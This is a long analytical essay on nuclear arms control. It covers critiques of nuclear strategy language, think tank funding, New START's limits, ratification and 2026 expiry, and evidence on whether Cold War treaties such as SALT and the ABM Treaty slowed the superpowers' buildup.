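Cohn's lecturers rarely mentioned countries outside the Cold War alliances. One who did, in a lecture on the spread of nuclear weapons, compared the nuclear powers to parents setting limits for their children. Another described India's nuclear test as "losing her virginity" and discussed whether the United States should "throw her away".

In the 1990s scholars in critical security studies, who examine how governments come to define something as a threat, began to study this kind of talk in its own right. Keith Krause and Andrew Latham argued in 1998 that Western ideas about arms control came from the West's Cold War experience, although Western governments presented them as universal. In *The Weapons State* (2000), David Mutimer examined the word "proliferation", a term from biology for the multiplying of cells. He argued that it makes weapons seem to spread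 by themselves, which directs attention to blocking exports and away from why states want weapons. Neil Cooper argued in 2006 that disarmament had continued after the Cold War, but that powerful states mostly required it of weaker ones while accepting few limits on their own forces.

Gusterson argued that Western officials describe their own countries as rational and disciplined and others as impulsive and emotional, so their own bombs seem safe and other countries' bombs do not. He called the result "nuclear apartheid". His argument extends Myrdal's complaint about the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the assumptions that make those terms seem natural.

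The argument is a good reply to the claim that nuclear weapons are dangerous only in the wrong hands, since every government can make mistakes, but it is a poor reason to let more governments have them. A country without nuclear weapons may also want its neighbours barred from building them, whatever it thinks of Washington's reasons.

India's case also raises the question of whether the language comes before the policy. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarizes a 2014 study by Runa Das of US-India relations after 2001. Das found that official language now presented India as a rational, responsible partner, while still marking it as potentially irresponsible. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed, at American urging, to let India buy it for civilian use, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation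 Treaty. Washington wanted India as a partner by then, so its interests probably changed before its language did.

### Did the language shape policy?

Early in her article, Cohn wrote that defence intellectuals' language "both reflects and shapes" American nuclear strategy, but by the end she thought it mostly served as "an ideological curtain behind which the actual reasons for these decisions hide". Her evidence came from lectures and conversations at one centre, and she did not trace any weapons decision from proposal to purchase. Her switch from plain English to jargon was not a controlled test either, because she was also learning more about the subject, and the men may have dismissed her partly because she was a woman and a newcomer.

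Government records support her second answer better than her first. When Kissinger privately admitted that the exact Vladivostok ceiling made no military difference, the defense secretary asked him not to say so in public. Officials who knew that a strategic argument was weak still needed it for Congress. In 1969 Gerard Smith argued for a broad freeze in the approved terms and Nixon still rejected it, although the military had strategic arguments of its own.

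The language has sometimes changed after the policy did. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, the anthropologist Joseph Masco lists terms he heard after the Cold War at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory. Warheads had "birth defects", got "sick", "went to the hospital" and had "autopsies". Scientists could no longer explode warheads to test them, and their main job had become keeping old ones in working order. These phrases are also good evidence that Cohn's observation holds beyond the centre she studied, since they describe the bomb as the vulnerable body.

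Other explanations for the size of the arsenal do not depend on language. Cochran and Arkin, who compiled data on the American stockpile, name rivalry between the armed services as one cause of its growth.

Cohn also overstated her case when she wrote that there is no way to talk about human death in this language. In her own footnotes she cites official estimates of deaths from a "limited" Soviet attack on American weapons: 2 million to 20 million from a congressional office, 18.3 million from the Defense Department and 50 million from the government's arms control agency. In *Limited Nuclear War*, the physicists Drell and von Hippel (1976) used standard data on warhead effects to challenge the claim that casualties in such a war would be low. Feiveson and von Hippel (1983), writing in *Physics Today*, used technical arguments to support a freeze on weapons designed to destroy missiles,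 which they argued would benefit both superpowers by stopping each from improving its ability to strike first. A more defensible version of Cohn's claim is that analysts could leave the dead out of a calculation without their colleagues thinking it incomplete.

The language's effect on decisions is still uncertain. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023) notes that scholars often cite Cohn's article but have done little to follow it up. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, lists as open questions whether the language distorts policy and whether it makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Larkin, a nuclear scholar who read Cohn as an undergraduate, admits she has become impatient with outsiders who recoil from the jargon. She defends it in part, because every field has its own terms and most people in this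 one want to prevent nuclear war. She also reports that specialists do raise moral questions, and that the closest she has seen them come to a fistfight was over civilian deaths in a "limited" exchange.

### What negotiators need

Negotiators have a practical reason to talk about weapons rather than peace. A treaty needs terms both sides can check, and inspectors can count missiles but have no way to measure peace. Disputes over counting rules had delayed SALT II for years, but vague language also causes problems. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty names no specific measures, so nobody can identify the day a nuclear state broke it.

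This is a strong defence of words like "launcher" and "throw weight", but it does not cover "collateral damage" or "clean bomb", which no inspector needs. It also does not settle what a treaty should limit, since the launchers that SALT counted were easy to check, but other weapons grew faster.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons outright shows what diplomats can do with a different vocabulary. Its preamble refers to the suffering of survivors of the atomic bombings. But the treaty leaves much of the detail of how to verify that an arsenal has been destroyed to later negotiations, so somebody would have to write the technical definitions if a nuclear state joined.

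Cohn thought critics who refused to learn the language would remain outside the debate, while those who learned it risked adopting its assumptions. She had no solution to this, but she doubted that fluency would give critics much influence, because she believed officials made their decisions for other reasons.

### Who pays for the analysis

Funding is a more tangible explanation for why experts rarely question nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined the donors of 45 leading think tanks on foreign policy and defence. They found that 58% listed money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91% from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56% from both. These figures imply that about 42 of the 45 listed at least one of these sources, slightly fewer than the "effectively all" that the study reports.

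Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. Direct censorship was rarer, though one researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Egeland and Pelopidas think donors have the most influence when they choose which people and topics to support. A former grant manager for the foreign ministry of a country under an ally's nuclear protection said the ministry had been "pushing conservative 'step-by-step' arms control thinkers" and trying to avoid the 2017 ban treaty. That is direct testimony that a government used arms control to crowd out disarmament, but it comes from one person.

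The study is better evidence of how widespread the funding is than of its effects. It counts 39 governments as relying on nuclear deterrence, including all of NATO, so it would include a Norwegian grant for work on an unrelated subject. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and the study did not compare what institutes with and without such funding publish. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists had taken no money from nuclear weapons producers in the previous year. Both have long worked for negotiated limits, so contractors' money cannot be the main reason experts favour arms control.

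Better data would help, but over a third of the top American foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*. Charitable foundations, the main alternative source of money, have been leaving the field. The Wilson Center reports that the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw too little measurable progress. Egeland and Pelopidas expect MacArthur's departure to increase the relative influence of governments and arms companies.

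## New START, its ratification and its expiry

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. President Obama promised more money for the American arsenal to win the Senate's approval, the most recent case of a president trading arms spending for a treaty's ratification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The two governments' actions since then are some evidence of whether its limits had been restraining them.

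### What the treaty limited

Each side had seven years to meet three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles (missiles and heavy bombers);
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not.

The third limit stopped either country from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

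The treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried. According to the defence news site TWZ, it counted each bomber as one warhead and one delivery vehicle, whatever the bomber could carry. The United States planned to keep 60 nuclear bombers, which would count as 60 of its 1,550 permitted warheads. The Federation estimates that up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles are available for them. American bombers have not been on alert since 1992, and their nuclear weapons are in storage, so counting full loads would have exaggerated what was ready to use. But the rule left several hundred usable weapons on each side outside the limit.

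The table shows what the two governments declared when the treaty took effect and at the 2018 deadline.

| | Limit | US 2011 | US 2018 | Russia 2011 | Russia 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

New START required the United States to make real cuts. Russia was already below two of the three limits when the treaty took effect, which seems to fit Gray's description of an agreement that records what a state has already decided. But Russia's warhead count then rose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an increase in the six months to March 2014, while the American count fell by 103. By September 2016 Russia had declared 1,796 warheads, and it removed about 350 to meet the deadline. Part of the rise was probably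 temporary, because Russia was deploying new missiles before retiring the old ones.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads as 74% below the 6,000 that the 1991 START treaty allowed. The comparison makes New START look stricter than it was. The 1991 treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so its totals included warheads that some missiles no longer carried. Neither treaty limited warheads in storage, and the United States and Russia each still have a total of roughly 4,000 warheads.

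American planners treated the limits on launchers as targets. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a force of 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, exactly 700 in total. Spare launchers and bombers brought the total to exactly 800. The spares included 50 empty silos that the Air Force keeps in working order, although senators from states with missile bases also wanted the silos kept.

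To get down to 800, the Navy disabled four missile tubes on each submarine and the Air Force converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia's foreign ministry objected that these launchers should still count, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The complaint had some basis, since in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the submarine tubes starting in March 2026, after the treaty expired. The Federation expects that work to take months or years and to meet opposition inside the government.

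### The price of ratification

In December 2009, before the treaty was finished, all 40 Republican senators and the independent Joseph Lieberman wrote to Obama that further cuts would not be in the national interest without a significant programme to modernize the arsenal. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican, led the bargaining over what would count as a significant programme.

In May 2010 the administration sent the Senate a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years on the weapons complex, the laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain warheads. It also planned to spend over $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. In November, before the Senate had voted on the treaty, it raised the figure for the complex to about $85 billion.

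The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. It needed 65 votes, two-thirds of those cast. Democrats and their independent allies supplied 58, so Obama needed at least seven Republicans, and he got thirteen. They included both senators from Tennessee, where the government planned to build a new uranium plant. Kyl voted against the treaty after obtaining much of the money he had asked for.

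The Senate also attached conditions requiring Obama to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. If Congress later provided less money than the ten-year plan called for, the president would have to report on whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

The Joint Chiefs set conditions for their support of arms control agreements in 1963 and 1972, but in 2010 they supported New START and senators did the bargaining. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, treats such deals as a regular feature of American arms control, along with weapons that begin as bargaining chips and survive the negotiations. He quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in 1972 that the SALT talks were being used "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Perkovich concludes that these deals rarely produce nuclear disarmament.

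Over the ten years the government spent roughly $89 billion on the weapons complex, slightly more than Obama had promised, but spending at first fell behind the plan. The complex received about $6.4 billion in 2010. The plan called for $7.9 billion in 2013, but the complex got about $7 billion as Congress cut federal spending generally. In 2012 the administration postponed a new plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, one of the two large buildings in the bargain. By 2020 spending had reached about $12.5 billion, when the plan had called for less than $10 billion.

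The missiles, submarines and bombers have cost far more. The analyst Erin Dumbacher, in a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized in Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, dates the modernization programme to New START's ratification and puts its cost at $1 trillion or more. The estimate for Sentinel, the new land-based missile, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *Forced Into the Right Decision?*.

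### Would modernization have happened anyway?

Much of the modernization would probably have happened without the treaty. The submarines and missiles were ageing, and Obama's budget of February 2010, two months before the signing, already asked for 10% more for the weapons complex. But the senators' letter had arrived before that budget, and the administration knew it would need their votes. Better evidence is that spending grew fastest from 2018, under President Trump, who thought New START a bad deal, and that the programmes have continued since the treaty expired.

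There is also evidence that the bargain made a difference. In the last years of the Bush administration, Congress refused to pay for a new warhead design, and in 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled plans for a new bomber. Obama promised that year to seek a world without nuclear weapons. The bargain committed a president with that goal to replacing or modernizing all three parts of the arsenal, which made it harder for members of his own party to oppose the work.

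Sentinel, however, is a poor example of the treaty's cost. Obama had promised to "modernize or replace" the land-based missiles, so extending the life of the Minuteman III would have kept that promise. Steve Fetter, who argued for that option in 2019, still thinks it would have been much cheaper. The Air Force later chose a new missile for its own reasons. The treaty probably brought some spending forward and widened support in Congress for that spending, but it does not account for most of the trillion dollars.

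### From suspension to expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and both governments stopped exchanging data. Russia said it would still respect the limits. It had reported 1,326 deployed warheads in March 2020, according to Defense Daily, and 1,549 in its last declaration, for September 2022, one below the maximum.

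The State Department later judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly at times. The department had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The Moscow Times (2026) quoted experts who called the offer "low-hanging fruit". Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," and his government never formally replied.

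Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension of the treaty's limits, but only Moscow confirmed the talks (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On 11 February, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made no such promise and said the United States had non-deployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it.

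### Ten months without limits

The Federation's estimates show how far each side could go with weapons it already has.

| Force | Possible extra warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks |
| US submarines | 400–500 in practice | many months |
| US land-based missiles | about 400 | long, with heavy demands on staff and money |
| Russian bombers | hundreds | relatively short |
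| Russian submarines | 200–300 | no estimate |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 | no estimate |

By late November 2026 neither government appeared to have announced any of these steps. In August Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) reported that Russia was still keeping to the limits and that no talks were under way. In October Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov again said there was no bilateral dialogue, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

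American officials are considering a larger arsenal. The administration announced a review of the nuclear programme in March, and in August NBC News reported that the Pentagon was drafting a strategy with a bigger role for short-range weapons. The Polish analyst Artur Kacprzyk, interviewed by Górski in *F-35s and new missiles*, expects new short-range weapons, possibly a cruise missile for the F-35 fighter or a mobile ground-launched missile. New START never covered such weapons, and Washington could have built them while the treaty was in force, so the current interest in them is little evidence of what the treaty had been preventing.

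An October report that the Air Force may buy land for 120 new Sentinel silos is also ambiguous. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) presents the possible purchase as part of a revised construction plan, and new silos could replace old ones without adding missiles.

Ten months is long enough to show that neither side was waiting for the treaty to end to expand at once and in public. Loading bombers takes days, and a government that wanted to send a warning would let the other side see it. Ten months is too short to show much about submarines, land-based missiles or new factories. It is also little evidence about secret increases, because satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile in its silo.

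Public figures for Russia do not fill the gap. *Signal and Substance* (Grey Dynamics, 2026) cites congressional testimony by an American admiral that Russia has about 2,600 strategic warheads, and compares this with the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of 1,796. The difference is not evidence of a buildup, because only the admiral's figure includes warheads in storage. The Federation's figure is not evidence of a breach either, because it includes an estimate of bomber weapons, which the treaty counted differently.

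### Restraint or a record of what both wanted?

The argument that New START merely recorded both sides' plans rests on how they behaved once it no longer legally bound them. Russia stayed at or near the limits for three years without inspections, then offered to continue. The offer required little of Russia, since both countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists, had planned their modernization on the assumption that neither would exceed New START levels.

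That assumption also supports the opposite reading, because the treaty set the levels. If planners in both countries sized their forces to fit the limits, the forces would stay about the same for years after the limits expired. The declared figures also show that each country was at or near a different limit. In September 2022 the United States had 1,420 warheads, 130 below the maximum, but it had all 800 permitted launchers and bombers and had disabled others to comply. Russia had only 540 deployed delivery vehicles but was one warhead short of its limit. The Federation thinks Russia had removed warheads from several types of missile to stay within it.

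The evidence from before the treaty expired is stronger than the evidence from after, and it suggests that the treaty restrained deployments. Without it, Russia would probably have deployed more warheads and the United States more launchers, though perhaps not many more. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, told senators in February that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States started a race.

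The situation since February resembles the unsigned pause in nuclear testing around 1960. Trachtenberg wrote in June 2025 that Moscow had no interest in "mutual restraint". Lavrov's conditional promise is some evidence to the contrary, but inspectors cannot verify it.

China's nuclear buildup is straining this arrangement. Its stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects 1,000 by 2030. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended options for expanding the American arsenal, and in June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, President Biden's senior arms control adviser, said the country might need more deployed warheads in the coming years. Biden did not order an increase. The limit suited American plans in 2010, but some officials were starting to want to exceed it, so it would probably have restrained the United States more in the next five years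 than in the last five.

The Trump administration now says any new treaty must include China, which refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia cut their larger arsenals. Perkovich, writing before this dispute, argued that recent administrations had made China offers they knew it would reject, because doing so helped win money for weapons in Washington. Nixon's demand for inspectors in 1970 had probably served a similar purpose. The evidence on Trump's motives is mixed, since he told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

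## Whether Cold War arms control slowed the nuclear buildup

Observers can see what Russia and the United States do now that New START has expired, as it did in February 2026, but historians have to estimate what forces Washington and Moscow would have built without the Cold War treaties.

### Four kinds of comparison

Researchers have tried to make that estimate by comparing the forces under a treaty with:

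- the plans a government made before the talks;
- the forecasts its rival's intelligence agencies made;
- similar weapons that the treaty left free;
- the results of mathematical models of how rivals arm.

Old plans are the most direct evidence of what each side would have built without treaties, but Soviet plans stayed secret until after the Cold War, so Western writers relied on American forecasts. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection on the agency's study of the Soviet Union, American estimators hardly ever considered that Soviet plans might respond to American ones. From 1971, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a volume of declassified documents, they also used the SALT ceiling as the "governor" of their forecasts of missile launchers and bombers. Because those forecasts already assumed the SALT limits, they cannot be used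 to measure the limits' effect.

Comparing limited weapons with unrestricted ones looks more scientific because both face the same rivalry and budget, but a shared budget also lets governments move money from one type to the other. If a limit led a government to build 100 fewer ballistic missiles and 100 more cruise missiles with the savings, the comparison would show a gap of 200 weapons, even though the arsenal would be the same size as without the limit. In 1981 the CIA reported that the number of Soviet nuclear-capable aircraft in Central Europe, which SALT did not cover, had more than tripled since the mid-1960s. Some of that growth came before SALT, so it does not prove that the limits diverted money to aircraft.

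The political scientist James Fearon traces the mathematical models back to Lewis Richardson, who in 1919 described an arms race with a pair of equations. In a standard version, a country's arsenal x changes each year by

k × y − a × x + g

where y is the rival's arsenal, k is how strongly the country reacts to it, a is resistance at home to the cost, and g is whatever makes the country arm regardless of its rival. With hypothetical values of 0.4 for k, 0.5 for a and 100 for g on both sides, each arsenal settles at 1,000 weapons. If a treaty then holds one side to 800, the other drifts down to 840 without any limit of its own. Now set k to 0 and g to 500. Each arsenal again settles at 1,000, but holding one side to 800 has no effect on the other. Two races that look identical from outside can therefore respond to the same treaty in quite different ways.

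In Richardson's model, countries react automatically rather than making choices. Later theorists used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both rivals do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to arm regardless of what the other does. If they expect to face each other for years, the threat of retaliation can keep both restrained, and Fearon notes that theorists treat this outcome as a possible arms control agreement. But both sides could also arm forever in this game, so a historian cannot use it to determine which of the two would have happened.

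Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, used games of this kind to compare three ways of calming a race: acting alone, bargaining without a formal agreement, and negotiating. They varied what each side wanted and added four sources of uncertainty: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misreading of the rival's actions, and leaders' imperfect control over their own forces. They showed that poor information can start a race between governments whose preferences would not otherwise produce one. A treaty that improves information could therefore slow such a race even if its ceilings were too high to matter. Their historical examples all come from races that did not end in war, so they are weaker evidence about the most dangerous rivalries.

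### A forecast tested against Soviet records

In 1974, five years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have between about 7,000 and 14,000 warheads on their land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared such forecasts with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

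Podvig's deployment figures add up to between 6,100 and 6,450 warheads in 1985. The total depends on whether 172 older missiles, each carrying three warheads aimed at the same target, count as one warhead each or three. The table uses a middle figure of 6,300.

| Estimate of Soviet land-based missile warheads | Warheads | Difference from the 6,300 deployed |
|---|---|---|
| High US forecast of 1974 | 14,000 | 7,700 more |
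| Low US forecast of 1974 | about 7,000 | about 700 more |
| US forecasts of 1975–79 | 6,500–9,000 | 200–2,700 more |
| Soviet plan from around 1970 | 6,200–6,500 | 100 fewer to 200 more |

Most of the 7,700-warhead gap in the first row, which is more warheads than the Soviet Union had on its land-based missiles, is forecasting error rather than an effect of SALT II. In 1989 CIA analysts checked the agency's record and found that every estimate published from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how quickly the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. The 1975 forecast was that they would replace over 90% of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but they replaced less than 60%. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, a declassified estimate from the mid-1980s, predicted that new systems would replace nearly all Soviet intercontinental forces by the mid-1990s.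 More than a third of the way through that period, about 10% of the land-based missile force was new.

The CIA analysts gave three reasons why they had often expected new Soviet weapons earlier than they appeared. They had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, some programmes had run into expensive technical trouble, and the Soviets had slowed some programmes to stay within arms control limits. Because of this third reason, treating the whole error as bad forecasting would understate the treaties' effect.

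The total number of Soviet weapons was much closer to the forecasts, falling between the high and low estimates made from 1970 to 1977. The mid-1970s estimates were right partly by luck, because analysts expected too many new missiles but only about half the warheads that the Soviets put on each submarine missile. Measuring Soviet restraint by land-based warheads alone would miss the growth at sea.

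The Soviet plan for land-based missiles is the best available guide to what Moscow would have done without SALT II. In a debate from the late 1960s to the early 1970s, Soviet leaders decided to have 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on these missiles by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. They later changed the mix of missiles but kept the total. Podvig concludes that internal factors, not necessarily the treaties, set the limit. The main factor was apparently the cost of converting silos.

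Soviet economic trouble is a separate matter from the cost of silos, and it probably came too late to explain the plan. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* describes a dispute over when the economy began to worry Soviet leaders. William Wohlforth dates this to 1982 or 1983, while Mark Kramer finds alarm in Politburo transcripts from 1980. Either way, the leaders had settled on the number of warheads years earlier, while military spending was still rising. Economic worries may help explain why they did not raise that number in response to Reagan's buildup, but so may SALT II, and the warhead totals are consistent with either explanation.

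Measured against the plan, SALT II prevented between zero and about 200 of the 7,700 warheads in the widest gap. Podvig mentions one possible exception. Before the treaty, Soviet designers considered fitting up to 38 warheads to their heaviest missile, which carried 10, and up to 18 to another that carried 6. SALT II stopped both sides from adding warheads to existing missiles. Converting all 278 of the heavy missiles and all 360 of the others in service in 1985 would have added about 12,100 warheads. Podvig thinks the Soviets may have dropped the idea simply because it was impractical. Even so, if there was a one-in-twenty chance that they would otherwise have converted them all, the rule prevented about 600 warheads on average, more than the rest of the treaty appears to have prevented on land-based missiles.

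Later events also suggest that the plan mattered more than the ceiling. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence assumed that Moscow would ignore SALT II and forecast about 10,000 Soviet land-based missile warheads by 1988. The Soviet Union had between 6,300 and 6,500 in 1988. The United States exceeded the SALT II limits in November 1986, yet the Soviet total was still under 6,500 in 1990. But by then the two governments were negotiating deep cuts, which gave Moscow another reason not to expand.

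This exercise is much less informative about SALT I. Soviet leaders made their plan around the time of the SALT I negotiations, and they may have chosen 6,200 to 6,500 warheads partly because they expected a freeze on launchers. Without one, they might have planned for more missiles.

### Why the United States kept building

American forces did respond to Soviet ones, or at least to what American officials believed about them. In the late 1970s many of those officials feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American missile silos. The fear depended on an American intelligence estimate that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had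 barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier.

The supposed window of vulnerability helped justify the MX, the Trident II and Reagan's missile defence programme. SALT had made the number of Soviet launchers easy to forecast, as the CIA's reviewers acknowledged, but it did not limit the accuracy of either side's missiles. Better information about launchers therefore did not prevent an American buildup, though it may have prevented a larger one.

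The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the United States did not drive the arms race and that American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to what its opponents had built. Podvig's account partly fits this view, since he attributes the Soviet buildup mostly to the momentum of the arms industry. But he finds no sign in the documents that Moscow was preparing a first strike, which does not fit the institute's picture of an aggressive opponent. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 9* (McAllister, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014), a discussion of a history of arms control, the political scientist T. V. Paul cites the opposite view, Matthew Evangelista's 1988 argument that Soviet leaders chose new weapons largely in response to American ones.

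The two views can both be partly right if they apply to different decisions. The Soviet Union may have followed the United States in adopting new kinds of weapons, such as the multiple-warhead missile, while its own factories and budgets determined how many it built. In that case, a treaty that stopped the United States from introducing a weapon would have restrained the Soviet Union too, while a treaty that reduced American numbers would have had little effect on Soviet forces.

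There is also little sign that agreements reduced American military spending. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass 1987) tested common claims about arms control against a set of cases, including the claim that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. A reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* summarized the book's answer as "quite the contrary". The American government's arms control agency commissioned the book and had an interest in rebutting that claim, but the finding is consistent with the weapons spending that the Joint Chiefs and senators obtained in return for supporting treaties. The finding supports the disarmers' case, but it does not show that the agreements caused the spending, because the government might have increased it anyway.

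David Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, looks at weapons instead of total spending and reaches a different conclusion. He says the United States cut its forces under the treaties and often failed to modernize what was left, while Moscow deployed increasingly advanced weapons and evaded or broke its commitments. He calls the claim that arms control moderated the Soviet buildup "questionable at best". The Kataev papers partly support him on land-based warheads in the 1980s. But they also count against the idea that the treaties let a determined enemy race ahead, because the Soviet force stopped growing at the level its planners had chosen ten years earlier.

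### Selection

Governments find it easiest to sign limits they already intend to respect. Suppose diplomats discuss ten limits, and both governments have already decided to stay within four. The governments sign those four and reject the other six. A researcher who later compares the two groups will find restraint under the signed limits and growth outside them, even though signing changed nothing. This selection effect can make treaties look more effective than they were.

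In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 Temp-2S road-mobile missiles by 1985. During the SALT II negotiations it agreed to eliminate the missile, which, according to Podvig, it already considered unsatisfactory. It had begun work on another mobile missile, the Topol, in 1977, and had 288 of those by 1990. Counting the cancelled missiles as a success for SALT II would ignore their replacements.

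The cuts that followed the Cold War raise the same problem. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for the CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argues that agreements to cap and then cut arsenals became relatively easy once the Soviet Union collapsed. He says the Moscow treaty of 2002, which limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, was quick to negotiate and led to the largest numerical reductions of any nuclear treaty. The two governments feared each other less by then, and would probably have retired many of those weapons without the treaty.

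But the choice of which weapons to limit can also hide a treaty's effect. Governments may negotiate hardest over the weapons they expect to compete in building next. Without a treaty, those arsenals would then tend to grow fastest, so if they grow only as fast as the unlimited ones, the treaty may have slowed them.

The best way around the problem is to look for limits that forced a government to change an existing plan. The battleships scrapped in 1922 pass this test, but the Temp-2S does not. Cameron's argument suggests that few limits in the agreements of 1963 to 1972 would clearly pass, because he thinks those agreements mostly served aims the superpowers already shared, such as keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The 1991 START treaty may be different. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of that treaty, finds that each side used the idea of strategic stability to promote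 its own competing agenda. If so, at least one side probably accepted some limits it would not have chosen.

### Missile defences

These assessments are most favourable to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. *Salt I* (1978), an evaluation written six years after the agreements, found that the treaty had a "clear and favorable effect" on the competition and that the main failure was on offensive weapons. In the McAllister and colleagues roundtable, Jeffrey Knopf counts the treaty as a breakthrough, along with the test ban and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

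Bad forecasting also exaggerates the effect of the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed each side no more than 100 interceptors at each of two sites, which looks like an enormous cut from the vast Soviet defence system that the Americans had forecast for 1975. But a 1976 review of past estimates found that improved Soviet defences had developed slowly and that the extra sites analysts expected had never appeared. It mentioned the treaty only after this, as a further limit. In 1981 the CIA named both technical limitations and treaty constraints as reasons why Soviet defences could not stop a large attack. The treaty probably prevented few Soviet defences in its first years. It mattered more as a promise that neither side would build a large system once its engineers had solved the early problems.

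Whether it also slowed the buildup of missiles depends on how governments choose the size of their forces. Downs and colleagues worked through an example in which one side's defences make each enemy missile 10% less effective, which raises the cost of doing a given amount of damage by about 10%. If the enemy then settles for 5% less damage, it needs about 4.5% more missiles than before (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), so the defences speed up the race. If the higher cost leads it to settle for 15% less damage, it needs about 6.5% fewer missiles (0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935), and the race slows.

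The American military argued that it needed multiple warheads to get through Soviet defences. Limiting defences should therefore have weakened the case for more warheads. The United States deployed them anyway, which suggests that defences were only one of its reasons.

### The general histories

James Lebovic's *Flawed Logics* (2013) compares the arguments of supporters and opponents in American debates on nuclear arms control from Truman to Obama. It concludes that the treaties delivered less than their American supporters promised and did less harm than their critics predicted. Lebovic argues that both sides debated numbers and verification when they really disagreed about Soviet intentions, which neither had examined properly. The book studies only the American side and does not try to calculate what the United States or the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties.

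His reviewers would complete his account differently. Paul thinks arms control did not greatly reduce the competition, and notes that over 50,000 warheads existed when the Cold War ended. Knopf judges arms control by whether it made nuclear war less likely, and thinks it did, because the talks let the two sides explain themselves and the treaties signalled that both accepted some limits on their rivalry. He also argues that specific proposals gave protesters something concrete to campaign for, whereas Stone claims the 1963 treaty led them to stop protesting.

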